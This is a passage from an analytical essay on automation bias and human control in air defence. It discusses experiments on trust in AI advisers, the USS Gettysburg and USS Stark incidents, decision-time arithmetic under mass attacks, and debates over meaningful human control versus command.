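Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce these errors. In a later experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This may be because people can check a wrong prompt but have nothing to check when the machine gives no prompt.

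### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a partly hidden picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

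Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would be impressed by it without knowing enough to recognise its limits. The results fit this expectation. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

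People also relied less on AI advice if they were better at the task. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. What the experimenters said about the AI's testing mattered less. People were 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers if told that the AI had been extensively tested than if told that testing was still under way.

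These results are better evidence about reliance in general than about automation bias. The main measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. The experimenters also made the advice wrong half the time, even when they described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which misled any participant who believed them.

More importantly, many participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who would otherwise be guessing is not showing bias by accepting advice from a well-tested machine.

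### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel. They wrote that relatively junior staff would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect those staff to behave differently from anyone else.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found a reason in their next experiment, when they ran the same task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the comparison group identified 52%.

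The cadets also followed wrong advice less often. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public, but these figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it.

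Cadets paid more attention than young members of the public to how well the adviser had been tested. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the description was favourable, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' behaviour is closer to the ideal of trusting an adviser according to its reliability, although in this experiment the descriptions did not indicate how often the advice was right.

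Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that under-trust was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If it does, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, which suggests that few were excluded.

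The experiment cannot show that military training made the difference either. The cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar, and they all came from one selective American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, since participants never had to notice something the adviser had missed.

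### How far the experiments apply to crews

Skitka's students followed wrong prompts far more often than participants in the two aircraft experiments did, perhaps partly because of when the advice arrived. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and other experiments have found that people tend to underuse an aid that works this way. Skitka's students received instructions from the aid while an event was happening. An air defence display is more like Skitka's aid, because the label is usually on the screen before the operator has formed an opinion.

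All three experiments differ from air defence in other respects. The participants learned their task in minutes, whereas a crew may have used its system for years. They could not wait for more information or call another unit. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and they were not under missile attack themselves. Machine errors were also common in the experiments, while a real operator may see one for the first time in combat.

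Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a colleague tested professional airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998) and found that they too made both kinds of error. Telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Dratsch and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

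Experiments with lay participants can therefore show that a tendency exists and what makes it stronger, but not how often a trained crew will accept a false hostile label. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with working air defence crews and a realistic share of friendly aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The US Navy's investigation of the cruiser *Gettysburg* is the most detailed recent account of a crew that relied on faulty information. The ship was responsible for the air defence of the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and fired at another. The Navy published a redacted version of the 152-page investigation in December 2025.

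The times below come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They are in GMT, in which the shootdown happened late on 21 December.

At about 17:00, the group launched air strikes on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships. An hour later *Gettysburg* lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and regained it just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

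The defending aircraft then returned to the carrier, and several things went wrong at once. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists them:

- The watch in *Gettysburg*'s control room was changing.
- A helicopter was landing on the ship, which reduced the coverage of its main radar.
- The ship's IFF was malfunctioning.
- The E-2D, the carrier's airborne radar aircraft, had a fault in its own radar.

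Observers aboard *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s that were still flying appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At 23:25 *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2 surface-to-air missile at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The two people aboard first thought the missile was aimed at a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, *Gettysburg* fired at the second jet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

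Around the time of the first launch, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

### Trusting a silence

*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found people at several levels had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's information. The investigators also attributed the error to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

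This differs from the Patriot shootdowns, in which the computer displayed a missile that did not exist. In the public accounts of *Gettysburg*, the computer showed the jets as unknown, and people concluded that they were missiles. Neither IFF nor Link 16 identified the tracks as friendly, and the crew seems to have trusted the lack of a friendly identification as evidence that they were not.

The value of a missing friendly reply as evidence depends on whether the IFF equipment works. Suppose, for illustration, that a track is equally likely to be friendly or hostile before the IFF check. If IFF fails to recognise only 1% of friendly aircraft, a track without a friendly reply has about a 1% chance of being friendly. If IFF fails to recognise half of them, the chance is one in three. A crew therefore needs to know about IFF faults as much as it needs the reply.

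Yet the people on duty did not know that IFF was failing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Others on the ship had known for weeks that it was unreliable. Crew members told investigators that old IFF data stayed on the screen, replies in the newest military mode did not appear, and replies did not match tracks from the network that combines several ships' radars. Link 16 had also become noticeably worse. Nobody properly reported these faults up the chain of command.

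The claim that the crew trusted the machine too much is therefore too simple. Automation bias better describes those who had seen IFF fail repeatedly and still expected it to work, but anyone who accepted a reading with no reason to doubt the equipment was uninformed rather than biased. The published findings do not show how many of the people involved in the decision belonged to each group.

The belief that all the jets had landed probably mattered as much as the faulty equipment. Close to a carrier that is recovering its aircraft, an unknown track is likely to be one of them. The crew assumed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air, which ruled out the most likely explanation for what they saw. According to a press report on Ubirata Online, there also seems to have been some confusion about whether the Houthi attack had ended. A crew that expected more missiles would have been quicker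 to mistake a track for one.

The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. The redactions make it hard to identify all of these or tell who saw them. But the investigators judged that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to Hodges, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent".

### Causes other than trust

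U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, cites a lack of training with the rest of the group, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but does not mention trust in technology. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up about a possible mistake and persisting until someone deals with it.

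There is strong evidence of poor integration. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and several people in its control room did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The group had also not sent the air defence plan to all the units involved. Without this information, even a crew suitably sceptical of its equipment would have found it hard to recognise the returning jets.

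Poor integration also helps explain the finding that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Investigators could point to specific things the team did not know, including the return plan and the state of IFF. Hodges could not ask good questions about an unknown track if he thought every friendly aircraft was already on deck.

Fatigue may have contributed too. The shootdown happened in the middle of the night, after hours of combat, though members of the new watch had just taken over. Tired people are more likely to accept the first explanation that fits, so fatigue could produce the same behaviour as automation bias. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how long each person had been awake and whether the same people checked their equipment properly when rested.

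The distinction affects what a navy should do next. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi et al., 2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can hide several causes and lead to the wrong remedy, often more training. Teaching *Gettysburg*'s crew to be more sceptical would not have repaired the ship's IFF. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and since the shootdown it has spent over $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis.

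However, the warning came by voice from people under attack and did not depend on IFF or Link 16, so software faults and distrust of colleagues' equipment cannot explain the failure to stop firing. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late to protect the second jet. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and for almost five minutes nobody in the battle watch captain's position ordered them not to shoot it.

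## Time and numbers: when a person cannot review each target

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and Captain Rogers aboard *Vincennes* had less than four minutes. A fast missile can leave a crew only a few seconds. A large group of slow drones can also leave only a few seconds for each drone. Each one takes many minutes to arrive, but the crew has to divide those minutes among all of them.

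### From the horizon to the ship

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves. Radar signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides such a missile until it is close. The atmosphere bends the signals slightly downwards, which extends the radar's view a little. In normal conditions, the greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object is about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

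where *d* is in kilometres, *h*₁ is the height of the radar antenna in metres and *h*₂ is the height of the object in metres.

For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 31 seconds.

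The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar takes five seconds to confirm the track and the launcher takes three seconds to fire after the order. The interceptor must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and takes ten seconds to fly that far. These values are illustrative, since real ones vary and armed forces keep many secret.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
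|---|---|---|
| Flight from the horizon to 5 km from the ship | 75 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Confirming the track | −5 | −5 |
| Launching | −3 | −3 |
| Interceptor's flight | −10 | −10 |
| Left for a decision | 57 seconds | 7 seconds |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for a decision to about an eighth, because the other steps take as long as before.

These figures are for a single attempt. To assess the first shot for five seconds and fire again after a miss, the crew must approve the first launch against the slower missile within about 28 seconds. Against the faster missile, there is no time for a second attempt even if the crew approves the first launch immediately.

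Published reaction times for automated air defence systems are often about six to ten seconds. Many come from manufacturers, who have an interest in quoting the best case. The figures may also not be comparable, because one may run from first detection to launch while another starts only once the system has a firm track. The example's eight seconds for confirming the track and launching are within this range. With a ten-second system, the crew facing the faster missile would have five seconds left, and with a six-second system it would have nine. An operator could press a button in that time, but could hardly check the track's flight history or ask another unit about the track.

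A close-in gun has even less time. If it opens fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, the slower missile arrives in under seven seconds and the faster one in just over two. Nobody can usefully approve each burst, so a person has to decide beforehand whether to let the gun fire automatically.

The time available also depends on where the sensors are. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres away. The crew would then have 13 minutes of warning at the lower speed and more than four at the higher one, if the radar could distinguish the missile from the waves and the data link to the ship was working. A navy can therefore give its crews more time by placing radars higher and further forward.

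Bode and Watts argue that people cannot exercise deliberate control over air defence systems partly because the systems are so fast. The calculation supports this for fast, low missiles, but speed is a much weaker explanation for why *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, because the ship's radar had tracked the plane for seven minutes.

### A hundred slow drones

Propeller-driven attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly at roughly 50 metres a second. If one approaches at a height of 100 metres, the radar in the example can detect it almost 60 kilometres away. A crew that must decide before the drone comes within 10 kilometres has more than 16 minutes. If 100 drones arrive together, the same crew has about ten seconds for each.

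The number of tracks a crew can review is roughly

*N* = *c* × *T* / *s*

where *c* is the number of people who can judge tracks at the same time, *T* is the time available and *s* is the time each judgement takes. If a judgement takes 30 seconds, one operator can review about 33 of the 100 drones, and three operators can review almost all of them.

Adding operators helps only if they can work independently. If one officer has to approve every launch, *c* is one for that step, however many people sit at consoles. A shared radio channel can have the same effect, as the overloaded circuit aboard *Vincennes* showed. There is therefore no single safe number of tracks per crew. A manufacturer's figure for how many targets its computer can follow is no guide either, because it measures only the machine's capacity.

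Friendly aircraft add to the crew's workload because the crew has to rule them out as targets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the air picture "saturated quickly" as aircraft returned to the carrier while the crew also had to attend to other tracks. The Houthis had fired only a few missiles and drones at the carrier group, so even a modest attack can overload a crew when many friendly aircraft are flying.

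### Approving a batch

A crew with too little time for each target can still approve every launch by approving many at once. Suppose 40 tracks approach from the same direction at similar speeds and heights, and none responds to IFF. The computer groups them and proposes a plan, which an officer accepts with one command. The officer has judged that the group looks like an attack without checking whether each track belongs in it.

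If each of the 40 labels has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The batch therefore has about a one in three chance of containing at least one mistake. For a batch of 100, that chance is 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, so one batch might contain several and many others none.

Approving a batch of targets can still be a real decision. If an officer knows that no friendly aircraft are near and sees 40 slow objects crossing the sea from enemy territory, examining each one may add very little. The danger is greatest when a returning friendly aircraft has joined the group and its IFF has failed, because the aircraft then matches the features used to define the group.

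An officer can also approve a rule, much like the firing doctrine in Aegis, instead of a list. The rule might let the system engage any slow, silent object in one sector for the next ten minutes.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes a similar problem in Ukraine's targeting of ground forces. Software called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video, or about 71 an hour around the clock, and people validate the targets. The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" recommendations, but gives no data on how long they spend on each one or how many they reject. Without knowing how many people share the work, readers cannot tell whether 71 an hour is too many.

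### The case for automatic firing

An operator who makes no mistakes can still cause deaths by delaying launches. Suppose 20 missiles approach a base and the battery has one minute to launch. At three seconds per launch, it can fire at all 20. If an operator takes another three seconds to approve each launch before the next can begin, the battery can fire at only ten. The other ten get through, even if the operator approves every launch the computer proposes.

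An enemy that knows a person has to approve each interceptor launch can time its missiles to arrive faster than people can approve launches. It then doesn't need to defeat the radar or the interceptors, and cheap drones make such an attack affordable.

Individual approval has to prevent enough wrong shots to justify these losses. In terms of lives, it does more harm than good if

*m* × *a* > *e* × *b*

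where *m* is the number of extra weapons that get through because of the delay, *a* is the average number of people each one kills, *e* is the expected number of wrong shots that review prevents, and *b* is the number of people each wrong shot would kill. If ten extra missiles kill two people each, the delay costs 20 lives. To make up for this, review would have to save ten two-seat fighters. However, a 10% chance of saving an airliner with 200 people aboard would also be worth 20 lives. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether airliners could be nearby.

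Ballistic missiles are the strongest case for automatic firing. A missile fired from 300 kilometres away lands after about four minutes, ignoring air resistance and motor burn time. It travels at up to 1.7 kilometres a second, so a radar that first detects it 100 kilometres away gives about a minute of warning. A ballistic missile's distinctive path also makes a mistake less likely than with an aircraft, but Nathan White's death showed that mistakes can still happen.

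The US Defense Department accepts part of this argument. As The Cipher Brief describes it, the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons allows systems to select and engage targets under human supervision for time-critical defence. This permission applies especially to defending fixed installations and to protecting ships and other platforms from saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle.

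The article goes further and argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a mass drone attack can cause more military and civilian deaths than supervised automatic firing. The reasoning is sound if approval is what slows the defence down. But if the battery runs out of interceptors first, or its launchers take longer to reload than the operator takes to decide, removing the approval step saves no lives. An automatic system may use up its interceptors sooner by firing at decoys, although an operator with ten seconds for each track might not recognise them either.

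The argument supports automatic firing only during an attack that is too fast or too large for people to review each target, so it does not justify leaving a system in automatic mode on a quiet day with airliners overhead. Someone still has to recognise that an attack has begun. In 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark recognised one too late.

### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the report of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation with the opinions and many technical details blacked out.

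The times below are local and come from that investigation. The distances at 20:58 and at the first launch come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the attack.

| Time | Distance in nautical miles | Aboard *Stark* |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | The radar detects the Mirage at about the time the captain, Glenn Brindel, leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:03 | 43 | An operator asks to send a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer, who is running the control room, replies "No, wait" |
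| 21:05 | 32.5 | The Mirage turns towards the ship, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The Mirage fires its first missile, and the tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for Brindel |
| 21:08 | Not given | The Mirage fires its second missile while the crew sends its first warnings and begins to arm its decoys |
| 21:09 | Not given | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

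The crew had about 11 minutes to respond after detecting the aircraft, four after it turned and two after it fired. The missiles flew at about the same speed as the slower missile in the earlier calculation. The crew also had warning from outside, because an AWACS aircraft had been tracking the Mirage for about an hour and another ship was relaying its position.

The crew was not ready to use that time. The investigation found the ship's defences in the following state:

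- The Phalanx gun was on stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first hit without telling the officers in charge, and had not returned.
- Nobody was working at the weapons control officer's console. When an officer went to use it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to move.
- The crew armed the launchers for chaff, clouds of metallic strips that can draw a missile away, only seconds before the first hit.
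- One fire control radar stayed on stand-by. The crew locked the other onto the Mirage only in the last minute.
- The equipment that should have detected and tracked aircraft automatically from the air search radar was out of order.

The U.S. Naval Institute adds that an operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because it went off too easily. Unlike the Navy, it describes the Phalanx gun as switched off until the crew put it on stand-by at about 21:08. The Navy's finding is more authoritative because its investigators cross-examined the people involved. In both accounts, the gun was never in automatic mode.

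It is less certain that automatic mode would have saved the ship. The missiles came from near the edge of the area that Phalanx could cover, so they may have approached through its blind zone. A badly connected wire had also made the gun intermittently fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that it was inoperable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's report concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed the attack's success mainly on radars and electronics that had not worked as advertised.

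Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. An unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that crews could set the gun to look only for certain objects, such as those moving at the speed of a rocket. If so, the risk to other aircraft may have been smaller than Brindel feared, though it could still have endangered a fast, low-flying jet.

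The main problem in the attack, which is often used to argue for automation, was a mistaken expectation rather than slow human reactions. The tactical action officer thought the Mirage would fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did. Iraq was fighting Iran, not the United States, and its air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months. Intelligence briefings had warned of an indiscriminate attack, but the watch was preparing to record the encounter for a routine report.

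Automatic mode could have helped because it lets Phalanx fire before anyone believes that an attack is under way. But the crew had to switch it on, and they were unlikely to do so while they thought the aircraft was harmless. A commander could avoid this problem by ordering automatic mode whenever an armed aircraft comes within range, but this would increase the risk to aircraft that are only passing.

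Three days earlier, the crew of another American ship, USS *Coontz*, had shown that it was possible to prepare in time. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the pilot never turned towards the ship. The crew therefore did not have to decide whether to fire, but they would have been far better prepared for an attack than *Stark*'s.

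The Navy changed its rules of engagement after the attack on *Stark*. Less than 14 months after that attack, the crew of *Vincennes* made the opposite error in the same region. The two cases do not show that the new rules caused the second error, but a navy that judged its procedures only by *Stark* would have had good reason to encourage earlier firing.

### Mass attacks in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has faced drone attacks on a much larger scale. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 attack drones and decoys and 13 missiles, according to the Ukrainian air force. These were spread over many hours and a large country, so the total does not show how many tracks any one crew had to judge at once.

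Ukraine automates different steps in different weapons. Its Sky Fortress network uses thousands of microphones to detect drones by sound, and computers turn the signals into tracks. Mobile teams receive the tracks and often shoot with hand-aimed machine guns. After the computers find a target, people still carry out much of the engagement, as Second World War gunners did.

In many interceptor drones, a pilot steers towards the target and software takes over for the final approach. The Cipher Brief describes a more automated design, Ukraine's Octopus, which is meant to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. People would still set the rules it operates under. According to the article, full autonomy remains rare, and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop.

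The article provides evidence about Octopus's design but not about how crews use it. It does not report any tests, the number of interceptions, the rate of wrong targets or how often a supervisor steps in. A developer could produce these figures by recording every engagement, including those the supervisor stopped, and letting outside investigators check a sample.

In Israel, the Iron Dome computer predicts where a rocket will land, so the battery can save its interceptors for rockets that threaten people or important sites. This automates the choice of which rockets to ignore as well as which to engage. Other systems, such as Arrow, handle longer-range missiles. By Israeli counts, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel during the 12-day war of June 2025. Commanders still decide how to divide limited stocks of interceptors and what each battery should protect,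 but public descriptions do not show how often crews approved launches one by one.

The Gulf states also operate Patriot, and some have THAAD. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the region faced the same combination of problems, as ballistic missiles left little time and drones arrived in large numbers. The Cipher Brief reports that both sides used thousands of cheap, partly autonomous attack drones.

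Independent evidence about the human role is weak in all three places. Analysts can use photographs and satellite images to check some claims about what got through the defences, but these do not show who approved a launch. Finding that out would take firing logs, recordings from the control stations or the orders in force at the time, which armed forces rarely release during a war.

Results from one place may not apply in another. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civil flights since February 2022, which removes most of the risk of hitting an airliner, though Ukraine also sends helicopters and light aircraft to hunt drones. The Gulf has some of the world's busiest air routes. Even if automatic interception proved safe over Ukraine, a Gulf state would need to test it with airliners in the sky, or close its airspace before switching it on.

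## Final authority: what the right to approve or stop is worth

An operator who has ten seconds for each drone may still have final authority over every launch. Final authority is a person's formal right to permit or stop an engagement, and governments often cite it as proof that people control their weapons. In 2013 a British government spokesperson promised that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The value of that promise depends on whether the operator has the right to permit an engagement or the right to stop one, and on whether they can use that right well.

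### Four powers

People use the phrase for four different powers, which require different things of the person who holds them.

| Power | What the person must know | What the person must do | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each launch | What the track is, and whether the rules allow firing at it | Approve the launch | The system does not fire |
| Veto before launch | That the system is about to fire, and that something is wrong with this target | Stop the launch in time | The system fires |
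| Abort in flight | That the missile is heading for the wrong target, and that it can still respond to an abort | Send the command before it arrives | The missile continues |
| Criteria set in advance | What will be flying, and how the system will classify it | Choose modes, zones and limits before a target appears | Earlier settings stay in force |

An operator who must consent to a launch needs a reason to fire, while an operator with a veto needs a reason not to fire and has to find it before time runs out. With the same weak evidence, a careful operator might never approve a launch but also never find sufficient grounds to stop one.

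The power to abort is usually the weakest form of final authority. The missiles from *Vincennes* took about 21 seconds to reach the airliner. To abort, someone would have had to discover in that time a mistake the crew had missed for several minutes. An abort is most useful when new information arrives from outside, such as a radio call from a pilot who sees the missile coming.

People who set criteria in advance have much more time, so they can consult engineers, study flight schedules and test the settings. But they decide about a whole class of objects without seeing the one that will appear. The default criteria are also easy to overlook, because a system always has some. A crew that changes nothing accepts the choices of whoever set the system up. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did this when it used criteria based on missiles from around the world.

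Having the right to use each power is also different from being able to use it. An officer with the right to stop a battery may have no working radio to send the order, and a soldier with a launch button may have no right to press it.

### The argument that authority can be empty

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" for the idea that human control over force must have substance. According to Bode and Watts, the group wanted to start a discussion about what that substance should be, and governments still disagree about it. Many agree at least that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control.

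The argument that formal authority can be empty extends this minimum:

1. A person controls an engagement only if he or she can change its outcome for good reasons.
2. This requires situational awareness, functional understanding, the capacity to scrutinise the machine's decision, and time.
3. In some engagements, at least one of these is missing.
4. In those engagements, a person may have final authority without having control.

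Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, which are awareness, understanding and the capacity to scrutinise. They add that operators should be able to abort the use of force. They discuss time mainly as a reason why people cannot meet the conditions, but it helps to list it separately because a well-informed operator can still run out of time.

The requirement of good reasons is plausible, because an operator who vetoed every tenth launch at random would change many outcomes, but luck would determine which aircraft survived. A better test of control is what the operator would have done if the target had been different. A crew that approves a launch against a real missile controls that engagement only if it would probably have refused to fire on an airliner shown by the same symbol, so a launch can be correct but uncontrolled. A captain who knows that a track is as likely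 to be friendly as hostile, and fires to protect the ship, is in control even if the target turns out to be friendly.

This test applies to one engagement at a time, so it can understate the value of authority over a series of engagements. An operator who could not have prevented the first wrong launch may still be able to switch the system off before the second. On *Gettysburg*, the crew had almost five minutes after the first launch to order a stop.

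The list of conditions is less secure. An operator needs situational awareness to judge a particular target, but someone who sets criteria in advance needs a good forecast instead. Functional understanding is necessary when the machine's label is the only evidence, but if an air traffic controller telephones to say the track is an airliner, the operator can stop the launch without knowing anything about the software.

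The capacity to scrutinise overlaps with both. It requires a second source of information, because doubting the system doesn't help an operator who has nothing to check it against. Bode and Watts contrast this capacity with over-trusting the system, which makes it sound like an attitude.

Even meeting all the conditions may not be enough, because in a crew, the person who understands the situation also needs others to act on that understanding. The officer who told Captain Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft was right, but Rogers acknowledged the warning and carried on.

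Finally, each condition is a matter of degree. Bode and Watts want all three of their conditions to be legal limits, but they ask only for "sufficient" situational understanding, so a developer can't know how much is enough. To make it a usable limit, lawmakers would have to choose a threshold, such as the share of false labels that a trained crew must catch in a realistic exercise.

There is good evidence that the conditions are sometimes missing, although not always the same ones. In each of the following three cases, people had the formal right to hold fire. The *Vincennes* crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not know how broad the missile criteria were and had about a minute to decide. *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that its IFF was failing.

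These cases show that the right to approve or stop a launch can give its holder almost no control, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators study shootdowns much more closely than launches that an alert operator prevented, which may never become public. Calling control "missing" is also too strong for some of the cases. Rogers could have asked somebody to check the altitude again, so he had some control but used it badly.

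### Control through design and command

Some military researchers think this is the wrong place to look for control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, and proposes replacing control with command as the standard.

Their model is mission command, a practice rooted in the Prussian army that many Western forces say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk, assigns roles and constraints, and monitors progress. Subordinates decide how to carry out the operation. In air defence, a commander might specify what a battery must protect, where friendly aircraft will fly and how much risk to them is acceptable. The system would carry out individual launches within those limits.

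The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a theoretical basis for a similar view in 2018. They argued that meaningful control requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands both the technology and its moral significance. Neither condition requires the operator at the console to make every decision. If engineers and commanders want a battery to spare airliners, and it reliably does so, it is responding to their reasons even when the operator does nothing.

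There is some support for this approach among those who want strict rules. Bode and Watts draw three elements of human control from two documents published in 2020, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots:

- Technological limits are part of the weapon's design, such as restrictions on the types of target it can attack.
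- Operational limits restrict where, when and for how long people use it.
- Decision-making covers what the human supervisor understands and is able to do during an attack.

Both documents treat all three as important and do not rank them. Bode and Watts consider decision-making decisive.

The case for command is weaker when the subordinate is a machine. Mission command works with people because subordinates understand the purpose of an order. If a commander tells a lieutenant to shoot down missiles coming from the north, the lieutenant will know not to fire at an obvious airliner, even if the order did not mention them. A computer applies the criteria it has. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge some of this difficulty. They assess whether the principles of mission command apply to machines, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context.

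However, it doesn't follow that control at launch matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that planning prevents 99 of every 100 mistaken engagements and operators catch half of the rest. One in 200 would still happen. Without the operators, that number would double, and without the planning it would be 100 times higher. Planning would therefore prevent far more deaths, but the operators would still halve the number that remain.

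The operators can do this only if they know something that the planners did not. If both rely on the same faulty flight data, the operators may approve the mistakes that the planners failed to prevent. Control at launch is therefore most valuable when the operators have a separate source of information.

### When consent does harm

If requiring consent for every launch lets missiles through, people can die. This is a strong argument for switching to automatic mode in a mass attack, but nobody then controls each interception. Control lies mainly with the officer who chose the mode, and extends only as far as that officer could foresee the results. Describing each interception as human-controlled because somebody had a few seconds to veto it would hide the fact that the officer made the decision when choosing the mode.

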